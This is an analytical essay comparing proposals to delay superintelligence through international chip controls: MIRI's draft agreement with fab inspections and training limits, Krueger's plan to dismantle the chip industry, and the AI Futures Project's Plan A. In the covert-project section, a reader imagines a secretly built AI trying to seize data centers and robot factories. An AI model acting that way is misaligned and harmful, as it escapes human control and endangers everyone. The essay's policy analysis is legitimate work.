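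Equipment faces stricter rules than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can keep making chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds its own supply chain and then withdraws. ASML would need both American and Chinese consent to sell TSMC an EUV machine for making AI chips. The United States could likewise block new machines for SMIC, but it would give up more than China because its side is ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede the American lead in AI.

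The agreement also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. In 2012, Gwern considered the idea of stopping Moore's law. The agreement would do this for AI chips, with the leading countries accepting the limit themselves.

### What inspectors could learn at a fab

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examined ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers, including fab inspections. Inspectors could tell what kinds of chips a plant could make by checking for EUV machines, and could estimate its maximum output from the number of machines and the floor area. They could also sample chips during production to check for any security features the agreement required.

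The upper limit would be very loose. If a chip design needed 15 EUV exposures, one of ASML's current standard machines could complete about 130,000 wafers a year, enough for nearly 8 million H100-sized processors. Most advanced fabs mainly make products other than AI chips, so inspectors would also have to check which chips a plant was making. A lack of EUV machines wouldn't prove that a plant was harmless either, since SMIC makes AI chips without them.

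Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell the products apart, because current AI chips have unusually large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. HBM makers and packaging plants would provide a second check. If a fab reported making 100,000 AI processors but packaging plants received 150,000, inspectors would know something was wrong.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds two methods from arms control. Inspectors would compare a fab's purchases of materials and machines with its reported production and continuously monitor what left the site. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar monitoring at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Chips are much smaller than missiles, and their function is harder to judge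 from outside, so chip inspectors would need more access than the missile inspectors had.

### Sixteen chips and two training limits

The agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. This would affect very few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

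Separate limits apply to training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The agreement prohibits training existing models further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not take those models back, but they could try to stop developers from improving them much.

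The chip rule is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 trains at half its maximum 8-bit speed, or about 10^15 operations per second, which is about two and a half times the speed assumed earlier for 16-bit runs. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small training runs, but a prohibited run would take a very long time.

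### Why controlling new production is not enough

Scher and colleagues reject a simpler treaty that would track only newly produced chips. Although new chips soon outnumber old ones, they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

If governments tracked only new chips, the AI chips already sold would remain untracked. At the growth and failure rates assumed earlier, those older chips would shrink to 36 million H100-equivalents in three years, about 5 percent of the world's stock. That would still be more than all the AI compute sold through 2025, and 1 percent of those chips, working together, could complete a prohibited training run in less than an hour.

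Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. With current technology, inspectors also have to know where a chip is before they can check what it is doing.

MIRI's appendix on locating chips sets a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. A table compares this schedule with the time each cluster would need to exceed the upper training limit.

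| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Most AI chips are in large clusters, so authorities would register most of the world's compute long before they found most of the clusters. They would finish registering clusters of 1,000 or fewer chips at about the time a prohibited training run on one of them could finish. The largest sites could break the limit within hours, so inspectors would need to be ready when the agreement took effect. The appendix assumes that governments would already be monitoring their own clusters of more than 1,000 chips.

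The appendix's last stage allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, but the agreement's main text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find.

Owners would have to report their clusters, and investigators would compare those reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. Investigators could also interview technicians who build data centers, pay owners to hand over chips and inspect suspicious sites. Satellite images and electricity data would help them find the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects got most of their chips through channels that investigators could trace.

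Smuggled chips are the weak point in that expectation. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough for a large secret project. The Chinese government has the best chance of finding these chips, but Americans would suspect it more than any other government of keeping them.

### Tracking chips from the factory

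Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should track AI chips from production onward rather than depend on finding hidden data centers.

A dangerous data center may not stand out by its power use. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a cluster of 5,000 H100s could matter. Such a cluster would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, but about 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts in 2023. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so power use becomes a weaker clue each year.

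Second, most data centers have little to do with AI. In 2024, other computing accounted for more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity use. Inspectors looking for suspicious buildings would waste much of their time and would ask to enter sites that run classified government networks.

The third reason is that fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips, which makes production a chokepoint. Scher and Thiergart expect that monitoring the fabs and important inputs such as EUV machines could prevent secret chip production for years, unless highly capable AI found other ways to make chips.

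This advantage applies only to chips that have not yet left the factory. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already existed in 2024 and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. There are far more now. Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, but making that secure against governments would take at least two years. Wasil and colleagues point out that existing chips lack such features, so governments would have to modify or gradually retire them.

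Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three use either security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips, and states could probably get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

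Baker and colleagues also observe that a country planning to cheat will choose the violation others are least likely to detect. An agreement is therefore only about as reliable as its weakest check. Excellent monitoring of fabs would not make up for poor knowledge of older chips, which supports MIRI's decision to cover both.

### Why the agreement restricts research

Limits on hardware lose their value if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that dangerous AI needs. At the threefold yearly rate discussed earlier, governments would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to a single H100 within two and a half years to keep the same protection. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the next step would be to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and also consider it morally undesirable.

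MIRI worries more about sudden algorithmic advances than steady progress, because they might come without warning. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. AI methods unlike today's might need so little hardware that controlling chips would hardly matter.

The agreement would therefore ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that makes compliance harder to check. It would allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. They suggest offering AI researchers incentives similar to those used after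 the Cold War, when an international center paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

The plan's research ban has no chokepoint comparable to ASML. A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments might not notice. The ban would still slow research by ending most funding, publication and legal employment. It would also be the part of the plan most open to abuse, since officials would decide which ideas people could study and share.

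### A coalition that holds the chokepoints

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without them. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Outsiders could not buy replacements for chips that wore out. If they rented computers inside the coalition, inspectors would see what they were doing. Members would get access to supervised computing power and technical help, while outsiders would face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members.

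This argument depends on China joining the coalition. The export controls slowed Chinese chipmaking but also helped create a second supply chain, which could supply anyone outside the coalition if China stayed out. If China joined, outsiders would have to build their own supply chain, which MIRI considers virtually impossible for state-of-the-art chips.

The argument is weaker for chips that outsiders already own. Roughly 9 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China. Many of these would keep working for years, and even a small fraction would be enough for a prohibited training run. MIRI therefore calls it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join, although a coalition might work without most other countries.

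Members would also have to pay to monitor countries that stay out, which could discourage small countries from joining early. AI companies in those countries could avoid the costs of compliance and undercut members' companies, whose owners would then lobby their governments against the agreement. A few skilled researchers could move abroad and greatly strengthen a foreign project. MIRI proposes making it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and funding other work for them.

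MIRI concedes that progress in algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take many years. A country with a thousandth of the compute behind today's best models could match them in a little over six years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or in 17 years if they improved 1.5-fold a year. The slower rate seems more plausible for researchers with so few chips, unless they already had capable AI models to help them.

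### If a founding member cheats or leaves

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

This might deter a small country, but it is much less likely to deter the United States or China, where most of the world's AI compute would be. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips first, and using force against either nuclear power could start a catastrophic war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

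A related weakness is that the council would have to approve each short-notice inspection by consensus. Members could request these inspections at suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Under the earlier treaty draft, a majority of the 15-member council could approve an inspection.

Scher and colleagues rely on separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts to reduce the risk. The other country could also treat a veto as evidence of a violation, but that would give it a reason to leave the agreement, not a way to stop the suspected project.

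### How long the limits would work

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI to a fixed level of compute or capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification should mainly give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. They mention rules on chip manufacturing, and perhaps on experiments that need a lot of compute, as a burdensome way to gain more time. MIRI's draft agreement includes both kinds of rule, so it should last longer than a training limit alone, but only for as long as the research ban works.

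The upper training limit is below the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but better algorithms have already reduced the safety margin this provides. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since R1's release, a developer could now match that model with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the prohibited amount. The technical body could immediately lower the limit for 30 days, but both governments would have to approve a lasting change.

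The agreement also lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become much stronger since then. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate a large part of its own development, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require much more intrusive monitoring, which would be especially hard for models that anyone can download.

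### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such an agreement. MIRI argues that many policies lack political support until a sudden change such as a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public concern. This is a fair reason to prepare a draft, but it does not make adoption likely.

MIRI expects that governments would adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China could begin by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each could start tracking its own chips. They could then set up direct lines between officials, notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together. Binding limits would come later, and then more countries would join.

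The early steps would cost far less than a halt, and they would be useful even if the full agreement never followed, because governments cannot control chips they have not located. But negotiations on this scale could take years, and the amount of AI compute sold has more than doubled since MIRI published its draft.

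## Dismantling the chip industry or supervising it

MIRI's draft agreement would leave most AI chips and fabs in place, under inspection. If the United States or China withdrew, it would still have its data centers and could start a large training run within days. Two proposals from 2026 address this danger in opposite ways. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, would remove the chips and the factories so that nobody could restart quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would keep building chips and factories and let the American and Chinese governments monitor and stop each other's AI projects.

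### Krueger's plan to remove the hardware

Krueger published his proposal in April 2026, after seeing a documentary that he thought presented only two futures, one in which governments spy on everybody to keep AI under control and one in which terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. He thinks there is a third option, because AI progress depends on enormous investment in chips. Governments could end that progress by taking the chips away, without watching what people do on their computers.

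The United States and China would sign first, and Krueger expects this might be enough to persuade other countries to join. Each country would need ways to check the others. Governments would compensate the companies they closed and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large markup. They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case any tried to start again in secret. Krueger sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is the furthest ahead and racing hardest.

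The buyback would be expensive but not impossible. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 50 million H100-equivalents sold so far would cost about $1.6 trillion, less than two years of current spending on AI chips and data centers. This probably overestimates the cost of the chips alone, since newer ones provide the same computing power for less money, but markups and payments to the chip companies' owners would add a lot.

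Krueger argues that if governments reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, consumers would mainly lose AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. A reader asked whether he meant to shut TSMC entirely. If advanced fabs stayed open to make phone chips, their owners could return to AI chips fairly quickly. If they closed, older fabs would have to supply the world's phones and laptops, and SMIC has shown that fabs without EUV can make AI chips too. A long delay would therefore also require limits on some of the older fabs, and consumers would notice those limits more than Krueger suggests.

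He also expects dismantling to work less well the longer governments wait, as chips accumulate, manufacturing knowledge spreads and downloadable models improve. Governments might drift into mass surveillance if dangerous AI gradually became cheaper, or bomb data centers and risk a world war if a sudden disaster killed many people.

### Plan A's inspected chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario for a recommended policy called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect.

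AI companies then keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems. Plan A therefore needs the chips that Krueger would remove, both to train the models and to run them.

Alexander gives several reasons not to go more slowly. Arms control agreements break down. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project might also catch up. And if better chips and algorithms let people train dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of doing it. He concludes that the two governments should get what they want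 from the deal within a decade or two.

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists the plan's rules for chips:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers register, accept inspections and meet strict standards against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.
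- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.

In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the verification hardware at less than $10 billion. The hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

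Paying for monitoring would probably be easier than building it and getting governments to trust it. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. He also disputes that the deal would need no trust, because each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes.

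Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds that the plan details how to make compute visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because the plan centers on a ceiling that two rivals must keep agreeing to raise.

### How quickly a country could break out

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons a ban would need to build dangerous AI. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. An agreement can survive a defection only if the other members can notice it, decide what to do and act before the breakout time runs out.

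The table gives rough breakout times for different starting points, based on the rebuilding estimates above. Each is the time until a country could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which may be too small to produce AGI.

| What the country still has | Approximate time to a large training run |
|---|---|
| A data center with 1 million H100s | Two weeks |
| A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s | Five months |
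| No AI chips, but working leading-edge fabs, memory and packaging | About a year |
| No AI chips or leading-edge fabs, but toolmakers that can supply it | Three to five years |
| No AI chips, leading-edge fabs or toolmakers | Ten years or more |

A country with older fabs could do better than the last two rows suggest, because it could make weaker AI chips in the meantime.

A government that openly left Plan A would start from the first row or better. It would also know the best algorithms, because the plan requires AI companies to publish their research. The other side would have days or weeks to respond, so the plan depends on being able to shut chips down remotely and, if that failed, on threats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a stalemate in which each government can destroy the other's compute if it accepts losing its own. That might deter a calm government, but it would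 be less reassuring during a war or a succession crisis, or if one side thought it had found a way to disable the shutdown switches.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI face the same trade-off. They want to halt dangerous progress while people keep using today's AI, so they would leave most chips running and accept a short breakout time. Their limits on equipment sales and their requirement that departing members give up large clusters would lengthen that time, but only if the departing country obeyed them while leaving.

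With the chip industry dismantled, the other members would not need to rely on the cooperation of a country that left the agreement. They would have years to negotiate, impose sanctions or revive the agreement if that country started building fabs. But they would have those years only if the country had given up its chips. A country that had hidden 100,000 of them could start training immediately, without rebuilding any fabs.

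### The argument over a covert project

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not dismantle the compute supply chain instead. The reader suggested that China, the United States and its allies could get rid of many existing GPUs, along with the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making them, and disperse the companies' teams so that their shared knowledge was lost. If the deal later collapsed, the reader expected that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to revive the deal.

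The lower end of that range fits the estimates for losing the toolmakers as well as the fabs. The upper end is plausible only if the knowledge disappeared, but a government that wanted to rebuild could hire the dispersed engineers, at least in the first decade or two.

One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the industry was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, and would be a variant of Plan S, the scenario's long shutdown option. The author's main worry was a covert project with, say, 100,000 GPUs. Such a project might be the most powerful AI project in a world that had given up its chips, whereas under Plan A it would be tiny compared with the legal projects and give its owner little advantage.

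The author imagined a 2040 in which the economy has recovered, but talks on how to restart AI safely drag on without result. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later. The author did not think the outcome of such a contest was obvious.

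A rough calculation suggests the worry is reasonable. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, 35,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. With algorithms 10 to 100 times better, they could do the work of 350,000 to 3.5 million H100s today. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If 20 percent failed each year, the range would be about 110,000 to 1.1 million.

The reader was less afraid of covert projects. The reader thought that in a world serious enough to give up its EUV machines, the American and Chinese governments would both fear AI too much to try one, and nobody else could hide so many chips. The reader put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70 percent and expected other countries to bomb it. The reader also believed that most GPUs break after about five years, and nobody would be making new ones.

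Another participant objected that fear would not remove the temptation to cheat, because each government could gain power over the other by secretly going a little beyond whatever level of AI the two considered safe. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating.

The threat of bombing is the weakest part of the reader's case, because the two countries most able to hide 100,000 chips both have nuclear weapons. The point about worn-out chips is stronger, because a ten-year covert project would have to rely on spare parts, whereas under Plan A it could try to divert some of the new chips that fabs would still be making.

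The reader also argued that a successful covert project would be more dangerous under Plan A. A secretly built AI that was smarter than all the others could try to take over some of the world's huge data centers and robot factories. If the chip industry had been dismantled, the AI would first have to build them, and other countries would probably notice.

### How much compute could stay hidden

A covert project is also a risk under Plan A, although the plan's legal projects would be far larger. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

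One branch of the scenario includes a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million, or 0.25 percent of the total. This is consistent with the 1.5 percent figure if that figure is a share of China's own chips and China owns about a sixth of the world's.

A project of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought more compute than that into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

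One reader was baffled that the covert project would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, since without the deal the leading companies would have reached it about a year after the pause began. The reply was that progress depends on compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, about 200 times as much compute as the covert project would have. A year of work at the leading companies would take the covert project 14 years if research speed rises with the square root of compute, but only about six if it rises with the cube root.

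Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the estimate of more than a decade depends heavily on the answer. Published research could also shorten the wait, because the covert project could copy every advance the legal companies made. Plan A is meant to limit this by steering companies toward progress through more compute, which a covert project cannot copy.

The reader who favored dismantling doubted that regulators could hold back algorithmic progress. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training technique that makes its models smarter, and other companies copying it before a small, overworked American agency understands what has happened. The reader thought such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by half at most, and was much more confident that governments could control physical objects.

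Someone who had worked on the scenario for months suggested a compromise called Plan A*, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms improve. In many cases this might add 15 to 30 years. Halting chip production alone would probably not add that much. Under a halt alone, reaching 100 times today's effective compute would take 8 years if algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, or 15 if they improved 1.5-fold. If governments also removed all but 1.5 percent of existing chips, it would take 15 or 29 years respectively, even if one developer controlled all the remaining chips. The estimated delay is therefore plausible only if the restrictions also cover nearly all the chips already in use.

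The participants also disagreed about whether those years would be worth having. Another participant argued that a pause brings much less benefit if nobody uses advanced AI for useful work in the meantime. The reader thought the world might improve by default, and would feel much better about restarting AI if the great powers of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now. People who expect politics to get worse, or who think alignment research needs stronger AI, have less reason to want a century's delay.

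### Controlled medicines and general-purpose chips

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules a global surveillance state. Alexander compares these rules with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say the rules have made the country a dictatorship. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

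He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from an average level of regulation to a heavier one than about 95 percent of other industries face. He notes that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chip sellers to identify their customers and certify their security. But those rules came with the decision to sell H200s to China, and checking exports to a rival is a narrower task than inspecting every large data center in the world, including those in the United States.

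An adviser to the US government on AI chip export controls takes the opposite view in an essay on LessWrong. People who defend strict chip controls often point to uranium, which has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity. Governments can make sure that uranium goes only to power plants without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, however, have countless legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that it probably does not exist.

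The adviser accepts some export controls and identity checks for chip buyers, but fears that whoever ran a strict worldwide regime would gain enormous power, at a time when many democracies are already weakening, and might use it to rule permanently. The adviser thinks that risk is probably much larger than the danger the regime would be meant to prevent.

The medicine comparison works well for Plan A's rules on factories, buyers and resale, but less well for the rule the adviser's objection concerns, that data centers must prove what code they are running. Plan A would address this with technology that lets a data center prove what kind of work it is doing without revealing its customers' data. If that technology works, the intrusion could stay limited to large data centers. Otherwise, the governments would have to choose between inspecting a great deal of private activity and trusting each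 other.

Leaks also matter more for chips than for medicines. If 1.5 percent of a medicine goes missing, some people may get hurt, but the rules still mostly work. The same share of AI chips could be enough for a major power to run a secret project.

Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 would reduce freedom. To make up for this, the plan would require companies to publish their research and give other countries a share of compute, so that many companies could build comparable AIs. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without these other measures. Scher and colleagues also admit that MIRI's agreement would open some pathways to authoritarian rule.

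Dismantling would avoid part of this problem because governments would have no AI data centers to inspect and no switch to abuse. But they would still have to search for leftover chips and keep track of former chip engineers, and everyone would lose the legitimate uses that the adviser wants to protect. Krueger's plan would probably need less surveillance than Plan A if the first search succeeded. If many chips stayed missing, governments would have a strong reason to keep searching, and the search could become as intrusive as the inspections it was meant to replace.

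### Phones and laptops as a substitute

A defector who could not get AI chips might try to link ordinary devices together. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Each device has little memory and exchanges data slowly, so thousands of them accomplish far less than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Alexander thinks the Chinese government could conceivably enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices, but not in secret.

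That share would fall as algorithms improved. If they became twice as efficient each year, a training run that matched today's frontier models would need only 0.16 to 0.3 percent of today's devices after five years. If they became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the share would take about nine years to fall that far. Coordinating so many devices would still be very hard, and today's frontier models are not superintelligent, but the safety margin would shrink during any long agreement.

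The supply of devices could also grow. If consumer production were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would have governments cap it with tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Alexander stresses that people could keep their existing phones and laptops and would not need a license to buy one.

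The line between consumer and AI chips is less clear than he suggests. He says a device costing less than about $40,000 does not contain an AI chip of the H100's type, but Nvidia sells desktop GPUs for AI work that often come within a factor of three of its data center chips on most measures. An agreement could classify these GPUs as AI chips, but its rules would then apply to small businesses and some hobbyists.

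Krueger's plan would face the same problem if it let advanced fabs keep making phone and laptop chips. The fabs would add to the stock of devices every year and give a country that broke the agreement a quick way back to making AI chips. Closing the fabs completely would prevent both, but as phones and laptops wore out, people would have to replace them with slower ones.
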